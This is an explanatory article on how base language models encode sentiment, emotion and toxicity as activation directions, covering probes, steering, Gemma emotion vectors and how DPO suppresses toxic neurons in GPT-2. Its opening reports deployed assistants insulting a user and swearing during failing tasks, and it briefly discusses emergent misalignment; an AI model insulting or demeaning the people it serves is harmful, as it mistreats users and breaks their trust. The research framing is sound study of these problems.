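# Toxicity, slang and sentiment directions in base language models

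## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers turn the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on sample answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used kind of preference training, uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely than the other. The two stages are not always separate, since some checkpoints that developers publish as "base" were already trained on assistant text.

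Web text contains many insults and much slang and misery. A network that predicts it well must continue an angry forum post differently from a condolence letter, and base models have internal directions that track such differences. Assistants built from base models occasionally produce insults, swearing or gloomy text. Researchers don't yet know how much of this behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from post-training, and a developer who wants to fix it needs to know which stage to change.

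In January 2026, Yuanbao, the assistant of the Chinese company Tencent, told a user to get lost when he or she asked it to debug and change some code. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) quotes another of its replies, "Can't you debug it yourself?", and reports the user's claim that the prompts contained no prohibited or sensitive language. Tencent apologised and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". A month later, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026), a man in Xi'an asked for a festive New Year image and, after several revisions, got one with an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. The incidents fit two explanations. Tencent's fine-tuning examples may have included rude replies, or Yuanbao may have learned the insults from web text, and post-training never covered the situation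 in which they came out.

There is better data on swearing. *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026), by the evaluation company Vals AI, reports a search for swearing in the written reasoning of 102 models across 200,353 attempts at tasks. Fourteen models swore, all released on or after 16 July 2026. Newer models write far more text and so have more chances to swear, but 21 older models with plenty of reasoning to search never swore in 38,080 runs. Vals AI's previous post, *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), describes one of the fourteen in detail. That model wrote the f-word in 50 of 2,655 runs, and most of those 50 were long runs that went on to fail.

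TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) notes that models learn from text in which people under stress often swear, and that later training normally stops models from doing the same. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals AI posts, suspects that laboratories now train models on harder tasks, where they hit more dead ends and the frustrated language of their training data resurfaces, but he says he does not fully understand the cause.

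In Frank's theory, both stages contribute. The older models were presumably trained on much the same swearing from the web, so web text alone cannot explain a change that starts in July. One comparison nearly isolates the effect of the later training. Fireworks trained Ember-1, its version of Moonshot's model Kimi K3, to match K3 with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Vals AI found swearing in 1.8% of Ember-1's runs and 0.5% of K3's. If the two models share their pretraining, as seems likely, the extra training raised the rate nearly fourfold, though this ratio is rough because the models had different numbers of runs. K3 already swore occasionally, so the extra training didn't need to teach it the words.

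### Activations, directions and steering

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation here means the value of that vector at one layer and one position. In GPT-2-XL, an older base model with 1.5 billion parameters, each activation is a list of 1,600 numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation as the vector for the token itself plus everything that the layers so far have added to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a prediction of the next token. Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can add a vector too, and the later layers will process it with the rest.

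A direction is a vector in this space along which some quality of the text varies. The simplest way to find one is the difference of means. Take a set of toxic texts and a set of clean ones, run the model on both, record the activation *h* at the same layer each time, and subtract the averages:

*d* = (mean of *h* over the toxic texts) − (mean of *h* over the clean texts)

Dividing *d* by its own length gives a vector *u* of length 1. The projection of any new activation onto that direction is a single number, which should rise with the toxicity of the text:

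*s* = *h* · *u*

The dot means: multiply the matching coordinates and add up the products. Steering changes the activation while the model runs, by adding the direction times a coefficient α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*u*

A positive α pushes the model's text towards the toxic side, a negative one away from it.

Suppose that activations have two dimensions, and that the first number rises with coarse wording and the second with hostility. Two toxic texts give (5, 4) and (3, 6), with mean (4, 5). Two clean texts give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). So *d* = (3, 4), its length is 5, and *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the toxic mean is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and that of the clean mean is 1.4, so the halfway mark is 3.9. A new text with *h* = (2, 3) scores 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6, just on the clean side. Steering with α = −2 moves it to (0.8, 1.4), whose projection is 1.6. Steering with α = −3.6 moves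 it to (−0.16, 0.12), whose projection is zero, which removes the part of the activation along *u* and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged.

Coordinates in a real model don't have such convenient names. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found, as they had expected, that their directions for positive and negative sentiment were spread over many coordinates.

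A steering vector can be built from two short prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each prompt, recorded the activations at a chosen layer, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations and scaled the difference by a coefficient, typically below 15. They then added the resulting vector at the same layer while the model read a new prompt. Without the vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with a line about the most disgusting thing it had ever seen. With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

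All of this assumes that the quality in question lies roughly along a straight line, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis does not hold for everything. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes, for example, that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for steering to work in practice. Most work on toxicity and mood requires only this weaker claim.

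### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Another way to find a direction is to train a probe, a linear classifier that detects a quality of the text from the model's activations. The probe learns one weight per coordinate, and these weights form a vector, so a probe is also a direction. Tigges and colleagues compared this method with the difference of means on film-review phrases in the smallest GPT-2 model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A random direction had a cosine similarity close to 0 with both.

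An accurate probe is weaker evidence than it looks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives two rival explanations for its success. One is that the accuracy can come from the probe's own training rather than from what the model represents. With 1,600 coordinates and only 1,000 labelled texts, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of those texts, even a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on fresh texts, and Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, in which a second probe learns random labels. The useful measure is how much more accurate the probe is on the real task than on the control.

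The other explanation, that the information is present but the model doesn't use it, is harder to rule out. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that a network can encode a property incidentally, so a probe cannot show what the network relies on for its task. For example, an activation may contain information from earlier layers that no later layer uses. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing the direction, as in the toy example with α = −3.6, and checking whether the output changes. If it changes, the direction probably mattered, though removal can also damage other information. If it doesn't, the model may still have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

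Activation patching is a gentler intervention that replaces the value of the projection with the value from a text of the opposite kind. Tigges and colleagues did this with pairs of positive and negative film-review phrases in Pythia-1.4b, another base model. Patching along the probe's direction reversed the model's classification in 16.8% of cases, while patching along a direction trained specifically to change the output reversed it in 53.5%. In the small GPT-2 model, however, the probe's direction was slightly better than the other at sorting positive words from negative ones, at 89% against 86%. The figures come from different models, so the comparison is loose, but a direction that detects sentiment well is evidently not always effective at changing the output.

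Probes need labels, and a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large set. Each vector, together with the strength at which it is active, is a feature. Most features are inactive on any given token, and a person can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it strongly. A persona feature, for instance, responds to a type of character, such as a toxic or sarcastic speaker. The name is a guess from examples, and steering along the feature's direction is one way to check it. Barez and colleagues add that training an SAE again from another random start can produce different features.

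### Valence, toxicity and register

"Offensive or gloomy" covers several qualities that often occur together but can also occur separately. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion or text is. Toxicity is language that human raters or an automatic classifier score as rude, insulting or hateful. Register is the level of formality, from slang and swearing to formal prose.

| Sentence | Valence | Toxicity | Register |
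|---|---|---|---|
| "You f\*\*\*ing did it, I'm so proud of you!" | positive | low | vulgar |
| "With respect, people from that country are not fit to live among us." | negative | high | formal |
| "We regret to inform you that your father died this morning." | negative | none | formal |

Emotion researchers also use the term arousal for the intensity of an emotion, whether or not it is pleasant. The first sentence in the table and a screamed insult are both high in arousal.

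The toy direction misclassifies such sentences because its toxic examples were both coarse and hostile, so it mixes the two. A friendly sentence full of swearing, at (6, 1), scores 4.4, which is above the threshold of 3.9 and so counts as toxic. A polite but hateful sentence, at (0, 4), scores 3.2 and counts as non-toxic. The same error can occur in a real model if a researcher contrasts abusive comments with encyclopaedia articles, because these differ in register and mood as well as in abuse. A direction should be called a "toxicity" direction only if it also classifies friendly swearing and polite hatred correctly.

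The opening incidents differ in kind too. Yuanbao's question about debugging is plainly hostile but contains no coarse words. Most of the swearing that Vals AI found was aimed at nobody. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*, from August 2026, describes a chat in which ChatGPT used the f-word, unprompted, to stress how awful a fictional character's behaviour was. The valence is negative and the register vulgar, but ChatGPT did not insult the user. This may not even count as a failure of post-training, because OpenAI's published rules for its models make avoiding profanity a default that the context can override, as Вильтовский reports in *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, for the Russian site Lifehacker.

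### Encoding, tendency and reuse

Three claims about base models are easy to run together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

**Encoding** is the claim that a base model represents a quality such as toxicity. A direction from the base model supports this claim if the projection separates fresh texts, clearly beats a control with random labels and still works on a different sort of text, such as politely worded hate when the direction was trained on crude abuse. A direction that responds only to a list of swear words shows that the model encodes swear words, but doesn't support the claim that it encodes toxicity. The claim is hard to refute outright. Barez and colleagues warn that low probe accuracy doesn't prove a property is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that a linear probe misses.

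**Tendency** is the claim that the base model produces the quality when it writes. Testing this requires sampling text and counting how often the quality appears. Activations are not enough, because a base model might encode insults well but seldom write one, just as a person who never swears still recognises a swear word. The rate means little without the prompts, because a base model continues an insult differently from a weather report. Showing that a tendency is absent also takes many samples. Inkling 2 Small wrote the f-word in about 1.9% of its runs, so a random sample of 20 runs would have missed it about two times in three.

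**Reuse** is the claim that a fine-tuned model's behaviour draws on what it learned in pretraining. It is the strongest of the three claims and the one most central to the puzzle. It matters most for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. If those examples contain no insults and the model afterwards insults people, the insults must have another source. Good evidence for reuse would be a direction computed in the base model, before any post-training, that also controls the fine-tuned model's behaviour, so that removing it stops the insults and adding it brings them back. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a steering vector can affect several features at once and produce the expected text in an unintended way.

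Comparing the directions before and after post-training is less conclusive. Directions drift during training, and Barez and colleagues report that a probe trained on one checkpoint works less well on another. A low similarity may therefore mean that post-training created a new direction, or only that the old one moved. A high similarity shows that the direction survived, but not that the insults depend on it.

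The cleanest test is to train two base models, one on more toxic text than the other, give both the same post-training, and compare the resulting assistants. If both are equally abusive, pretraining on toxic text was not the source. Such experiments are rare because they are expensive, but Barez and colleagues cite one on a different subject. Researchers trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text, and the filtering kept out knowledge used as a proxy for biological hazards.

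## Sentiment and emotion directions found in base models

Evidence that text prediction alone can produce a representation of sentiment is older than the GPT models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They used a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. It processed text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time and updated a running state of 4,096 numbers, called units. It was trained only to predict the next byte, without sentiment labels.

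Radford and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the network's final state, with a penalty that favours using few units, and noticed that it relied almost entirely on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, that unit's values formed two clusters, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on its value classified 92.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. This "sentiment neuron" is a direction in the sense used here, and it happens to line up with a single coordinate.

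The unit also affected what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues held it at +1, the network wrote reviews from happy customers, and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken goods and "a waste of time and money". The complaints still contained some praise. Radford and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

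Why the unit arose is an open question. Radford and colleagues guess that sentiment helps prediction. For example, a reviewer who has spent two sentences complaining about a jacket's zip will probably not go on to recommend the jacket. Product reviews are close to the best case for this, because they mostly express sentiment. On two datasets that test for subjectivity and opinion polarity, the same network did no better than other methods that learn without labels. Radford and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. A base model trained on general web text is therefore a harder and more relevant test.

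### Valence and arousal in word vectors

Simpler systems also learn some of this. A word vector, or static embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word and stays the same in every sentence. An algorithm learns these numbers from the words that tend to appear nearby.

In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as good to bad. They repeatedly found the same three dimensions in the ratings, which researchers now call valence (how pleasant a thing is), arousal and dominance (how powerful it is). Emotions can be classified by the first two. "Terrified" is unpleasant and high in arousal, "gloomy" is unpleasant and low, "ecstatic" is pleasant and high, and "serene" is pleasant and low. An angry outburst and a hopeless one may have the same valence, so a valence direction alone cannot distinguish abuse from gloom.

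Hollis and Westbury (2016), in *The principals of meaning*, looked for these dimensions in word vectors that Google had trained on news. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the vectors of 12,344 words. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. It uses no human ratings. They then compared each component with ratings, using the correlation *r*, which is 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one. The first component tracked how common a word is, the second tracked how concrete it is, and the fifth tracked valence, at *r* = 0.50. No component matched arousal well enough to be labelled as arousal. *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021) also reports that valence is prominent in the similarities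 between such vectors and arousal is missing.

Arousal does appear when the method can use human ratings. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) fitted a direction to ratings of nearly 14,000 English words, using GloVe, another set of word vectors. The fitted values correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. The vectors evidently contain information about arousal, but it is not one of the main ways in which they differ.

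A likely reason is that arousal depends more on the situation than valence does. For example, waiting is calm at a bus stop and tense outside an operating theatre. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for a similar gap in a finished assistant, where single words predicted valence at 0.71 and arousal at 0.23.

Word vectors also show how broad a valence direction is. The negative end of Plisiecki's direction includes words of moral condemnation, such as "disgusting" and "vile", and words about crime, such as "accusations" and "violent". A court report would therefore score as negative, much as an insult would.

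### Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges and colleagues tested, among other things, whether a base model can capture how a sentence uses a word, which a word vector cannot do. They used base models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" uses artificial film reviews to find a sentiment direction. In each review, the writer either found a movie incredible and enjoyed it, or found it horrible and hated it. The paper compares five methods: the difference of means, a probe, PCA, clustering the activations into two groups, and training the direction to change the output. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, any two of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.73. PCA and clustering, which use no labels, found directions similar to those from the methods with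 labels, so the labels are unlikely to have created the direction. In one Pythia model, a direction fitted to English adjectives also gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, though these were only checked by eye.

Negation is a stricter test of whether the sentiment direction reflects meaning in context. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" are negative in themselves but not in context. Their projections onto the direction were negative after the first layer of GPT-2 small but had usually become positive by the tenth. Across 27 such examples, the sign changed in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method used to find the direction. A fixed word vector could not produce this change. Interventions along the direction also transferred best from the artificial reviews to real ones in the middle layers. If the direction captured only a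 property of single words, they should have transferred best in the first or last layers.

Pythia-2.8b carries sentiment on the commas after emotional phrases as well as on the words themselves. Tigges and colleagues gave the model short stories in which John hates parties, Mary loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". They then replaced activations with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed, and measured how much the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers shrank. Replacing the activations for whole phrases such as "John hates parties," shrank the gap by 75%. Replacing only those for the words shrank it by 38%, and only those for the commas by 37%.

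A comma, which expresses no sentiment itself, carried about as much of the relevant information as the words before it. Tigges and colleagues call this summarization. It can also happen at names and nouns. In the film reviews, sentiment information collected at the word "movie" in the small GPT-2. Summarization increases with distance. The full stop after a statement of preference had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase before it when the next part of the story followed directly, and 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

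Their largest test used real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They had Pythia-2.8b label reviews as positive or negative and kept only those that contained a comma and were labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the total above chance. Removing random directions changed the result by less than 1%.

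This shows that the model uses the sentiment information, at least for this task. It doesn't show that one direction holds all of that information, because 62% accuracy is still better than guessing. Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction could be split into several more specific ones. Labelling a review is also different from writing one, and their evidence on writing is a small demonstration with GPT-2 small and one prompt, an enthusiastic review cut off mid-sentence. As they added larger negative multiples of the direction, the completions became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent.

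### 171 emotions in Gemma 2

Hollowell (2026) has since studied the split into more specific feelings in a much larger base model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. The paper, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeats a procedure that Anthropic researchers developed on a finished assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because Hollowell used a base model, whatever the procedure finds in it comes from pretraining.

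The raw material was 205,200 short stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, such as a denied scholarship or a neighbour who wants a fence. Its instructions were never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Hollowell checked 300 stories by hand and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

Gemma then read the stories. For each one, Hollowell averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the character's state should be clear. The vector for an emotion *e* is again a difference of means:

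*v*ₑ = (mean over the stories about *e*) − (mean over the stories about all 171 emotions)

This gives a vector of 4,608 numbers for each emotion at each of Gemma's 46 layers. These vectors may also pick up things unrelated to emotion, such as formatting. Hollowell therefore ran 500 emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the components that explained half of the variation in the activations, and removed them from every emotion vector. This removed 18% of the vectors' variance.

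Hollowell's main results come from applying PCA to all 171 vectors at layer 31, two thirds of the way up the model. The first component accounts for 26.7% of the variance, with optimistic, kind and cheerful at one end and terrified, hysterical and frightened at the other. Psychologists collected pleasantness ratings for 45 of the words in the 1970s, and the words' positions on the component correlate with those ratings at *r* = 0.72. The margin of error is wide, from 0.54 to 0.85, because there are so few words, but none of 5,000 random reshufflings of the ratings produced a correlation as high. Valence is the largest difference between the vectors, and PCA found it without using the ratings.

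The second component, with 13.4% of the variance, runs from nostalgic, serene and depressed to playful, outraged and indignant. It correlates with human ratings of arousal at 0.67, nearly the figure for Claude. Hollowell still does not count arousal as replicated, because an axis also had to remain stable across layers and across sets of emotions of different sizes. Arousal failed on both counts:

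- When Hollowell repeated the PCA with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in about two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.
- In the layers before the 27th, the second component's correlation with arousal swung between about −0.4 and +0.5. It was steadily positive only from layer 27 on.

Valence had no such trouble. Its correlation was already around 0.5 in the early layers and averaged 0.735 in layers 27 to 34.

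The strict judgement on arousal concerns whether it has its own axis more than whether the information is present. When Hollowell fitted several components to the ratings together, the correlation rose to 0.89. The extra freedom of such a fit inflates the correlation somewhat, but as with the word vectors, arousal can be recovered with the help of ratings and has no fixed axis of its own.

Gemma's vectors separate angry states from gloomy ones. Hollowell used a clustering algorithm to sort the 171 emotions into ten families. The tightest family has 17 members, including furious, hostile and hateful. On average, 95% of each member's ten nearest neighbours were in the same family. Depressed, lonely and worthless fell into another family of 32, and scornful and contemptuous into a third family. About a third of the assignments change when the algorithm starts from another random point, but the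 anger family is among the stable ones.

In a side result, Hollowell found that 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the negative side of the first component in the base Gemma model. This imbalance comes from the list, which contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones, rather than from a gloomy bias in the model. Based on newer human ratings, available for 161 of the words, 101 would be expected to fall on the negative side, but only 88 did. The result concerns how Gemma represents emotions and doesn't show how often it writes about them.

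*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up, adds the smaller base models of the family. Valence correlates with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.72 in the models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, while the correlation for arousal rises with size, from 0.50 to 0.58 to 0.67. The valence axis therefore doesn't require a large model. However, the three results are not fully independent, because the study used the same stories for all three models and Google trained the two smaller ones to imitate a larger model.

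### How much comes from the words alone

The stories never name their emotion, but a story about fear still uses different words from a story about boredom. To test how much vocabulary alone could explain, Hollowell repeated the procedure without running the model. For the same stories, Hollowell averaged the static vectors that Gemma looks up for each token before the first layer, then applied the same subtraction and cleaning. These averages don't depend on word order or context.

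| Measure | Starting vectors only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first component with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of second component with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Much of the valence structure is already in the starting vectors, before any layer has acted. Squaring the correlations gives a rough idea of what the layers add. The starting vectors account for about 23% of the variation in the valence ratings, and layer 31 accounts for about 52%. For arousal, the share rises from 3% to 45%. The follow-up found a similar pattern in the smaller models. Their starting vectors gave correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 for valence, but Hollowell could not distinguish the correlations for arousal from chance.

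The starting vectors are a product of pretraining, so the baseline doesn't weaken the claim that base models encode valence. It does change what the claim means, because much of an "emotion vector" may be a record of which words occur together, and a model could learn that without tracking who feels what in a story. The negation results in GPT-2 are better evidence that models encode more than this, because the projection changed while the words stayed the same. The arousal result in Gemma also suggests this, since most of the arousal representation is built in the layers.

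A similar check would be useful for toxicity directions, since slurs and swear words are more reliable signs of toxic text than any word is of sadness.

### Three doubts about the Gemma result

Claude wrote all the stories from a prompt that asked it to convey emotion through body language, dialogue and thoughts. People writing on the web are often less explicit, or express a mood without describing anybody. By his own description, Hollowell measured how Gemma represents emotion as Claude renders it in fiction. The choice of stories can change the results a good deal. Hollowell cites work by van der Ben and colleagues on two other models, in which the correlation with arousal was about 0.2 with one set of stories and above 0.4 with another.

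Hollowell tested the vectors on other text, 47,274 documents from web corpora and chat logs. In the 723 documents that activated them most, the more similar two vectors were, the more the projections onto them tended to rise and fall together from token to token, with a correlation of *r* = 0.907 between the two kinds of similarity. Some of that agreement is automatic, because if activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two projections would equal the cosine similarity of the two vectors, whatever the vectors meant. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the test is somewhat informative, but less than 0.907 suggests.

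The tokens on which the vectors peak raise a second doubt. For each of the 171 vectors, Hollowell found the token in the collection with the highest projection. In 90 cases, or 52.6%, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". The share of peaks unrelated to the emotion may be higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining words fitted the emotion. The numerals were mostly digits in placeholders like "NAME_1", which replace people's names in one of the chat logs. Eight of the ten vectors in a group of joyful emotions peaked on the same digit in the same chat. Of the 148 top documents that contained the emotion's name, only 9 had their peak on that word.

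Random directions also peaked on such tokens 66% of the time, so the emotion vectors do better than chance, and part of the problem comes from looking at extremes at all. The passages around the peaks usually fit the emotion, though a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". The vectors may also be picking up real sentiment at these tokens, since Tigges and colleagues found that base models gather sentiment at commas and names, and a placeholder stands where a name would. Hollowell's results can't distinguish the two explanations. Doing so would require removing the vectors at those positions only and checking whether the output changes. Until someone runs that experiment, the token where a vector peaks is a poor guide to what the vector means.

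The most serious gap is that Hollowell did not intervene in the model. Multiplying the vector for "angry" by the weights that turn activations into predictions gives high scores to "anger", "rage" and "angrily". This suggests a link between the vectors and the vocabulary, but it is a calculation on the weights, and Gemma generated no text in the experiment. Tigges and colleagues did intervene in base models, but the models were much smaller, and they tested only good and bad sentiment in reviews and simple stories. The Anthropic researchers steered Claude's base model along emotion vectors and, Hollowell reports, shifted its measured preferences. Hollowell leaves steering Gemma to later work. Adding the vector for "hostile" to base Gemma might make the model insult the reader. It might equally produce a calm, polite story about a hostile man, since the vector was made from that kind of text.

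## Toxicity directions in pretrained models, before and after preference training

Unlike Hollowell, researchers who study toxicity directions have intervened on them and trained the models further. Most of their work follows *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which examined GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers, before and after DPO made it less toxic.

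### How a value vector writes to the residual stream

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream twice. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part (also called the MLP) then works on each position separately. The feed-forward part consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium. Each neuron has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*, both as long as the residual stream. If *x* is the residual stream when it reaches the feed-forward part, the part adds

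*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*₄₀₉₆*v*₄₀₉₆, where *m*ᵢ = σ(*k*ᵢ · *x*)

σ is an activation function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. The key determines when a neuron fires and how strongly. When it fires, the neuron adds its value vector, scaled by the strength of the activation, to the residual stream.

Value vectors are weights, so they are the same for every text, and a researcher can inspect them without running the model. The dot product of a neuron's value vector with the vector for a token shows whether the neuron makes that token more likely when it fires. Ranking the vocabulary by this product puts the words the neuron promotes most at the top.

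In the toy example from the first section, the toxic direction is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a neuron has the key (−1, 1) and the value vector (3, 4), and σ turns negative numbers into zero. For the activation (2, 3), the dot product with the key is 1, so the neuron adds (3, 4) and the activation becomes (5, 7). The projection onto the toxic direction rises from 3.6 to 8.6. Suppose instead that earlier layers had shifted the activation slightly, to (2.5, 2.5). The dot product would be 0, so the neuron would add nothing, even though its value vector is just as toxic as before. The projection would be 3.5.

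### The toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues first trained a probe on Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They used 561,808 comments and kept a tenth of them for testing. For each comment, they averaged the last layer's residual stream over all tokens. The probe classified 94% of the test comments correctly.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most Jigsaw comments are harmless. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained the same kind of probe on a Jigsaw set with 15,294 toxic comments and 144,277 harmless ones. Labeling every comment in that set harmless would be 90.4% accurate, and their probe was 94.3% accurate. Lee and colleagues' larger set may have had a different proportion of toxic comments. A fairer measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly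 chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Li and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.862 on separate test data, which is good but far from perfect.

Lee and colleagues then compared the probe with all the value vectors in GPT-2 medium (24 × 4,096, or 98,304) and kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity. These vectors promote several kinds of words:

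- swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash"
- insults to a person's intelligence or character, such as "idiots", "delusional" and "arrogant"
- moral condemnation, such as "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward"
- sexual terms

In a PCA-like decomposition of the 128 vectors, the first component corresponded to insults and swearing and the second to sexual vocabulary. The third was mostly about women's bodies, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the dataset and the model.

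Some of these vectors promote no swear words, so GPT-2 represents more than a list of obscenities. It is less clear that the vectors have toxicity in common, because the condemning words resemble the negative end of Plisiecki's valence direction, and sexual terms needn't be hostile. "Toxic" here means roughly what Jigsaw's labels covered, which is a mix of valence, register and subject matter.

To test whether the vectors affect the output, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-2 the 1,199 hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of unfinished sentences that tend to elicit offensive continuations. As the model generated text, they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer. They scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary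 text, and chose the multiples so that perplexity rose about as much as it did under DPO.

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtracting the probe | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtracting one value vector from layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtracting the first component of the 128 | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting a single value vector removed about a third of the measured toxicity. Given the prompt "You are such a piece of", the unchanged model wrote an obscenity, but with the vector subtracted it wrote "work", followed by text about having worked on this for a while.

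They subtracted the vectors after the last layer, where the model only has to turn the activation into a prediction, so subtracting a vector that promotes swear words comes close to lowering the scores of those words directly. The test shows that the vectors can control which words come out, but it gives little evidence about whether earlier layers use any representation of an insult. Tigges and colleagues ran a more demanding test of this kind when they removed the sentiment direction at every layer.

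### What DPO changed and what it left

For the second half of the study, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own most likely one. They produced the toxic one with a technique called PPLM, which pushes a model's activations towards whatever a classifier detects, and the classifier was their toxicity probe. DPO then minimised

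−log σ( β [ log (π(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊)) − log (π(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋)) ] )

where *y*₊ is the clean continuation, *y*₋ the toxic one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the frozen base model. In this formula σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the clean text becomes more likely and the toxic text less likely, both relative to the base model. β sets how closely the training holds the new model to the old one. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

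Toxicity on the hard prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the base model. However, the average activation of the toxic neurons dropped on the same 1,199 prompts.

Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to an offset, a fairly consistent shift that moves the residual stream out of the region where the toxic keys respond. In the toy example, the offset is the shift from (2, 3) to (2.5, 2.5).

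The offset comes from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the direction opposite to the offset. These changes still produce the offset because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero, which reverses the direction of each change. If a neuron's activation is −0.05 and DPO moves its value vector by 0.02 in one direction, the neuron contributes 0.001 in the other. One such contribution is negligible, but they add up because each layer has 4,096 neurons and most of them are inactive at any moment.

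On this account, DPO teaches the model to bypass its toxic vectors but leaves them in place, so the suppressed behaviour can return. This shows that the components needed to write an insult existed before DPO, but not that a trained model reuses them when it still writes insults.

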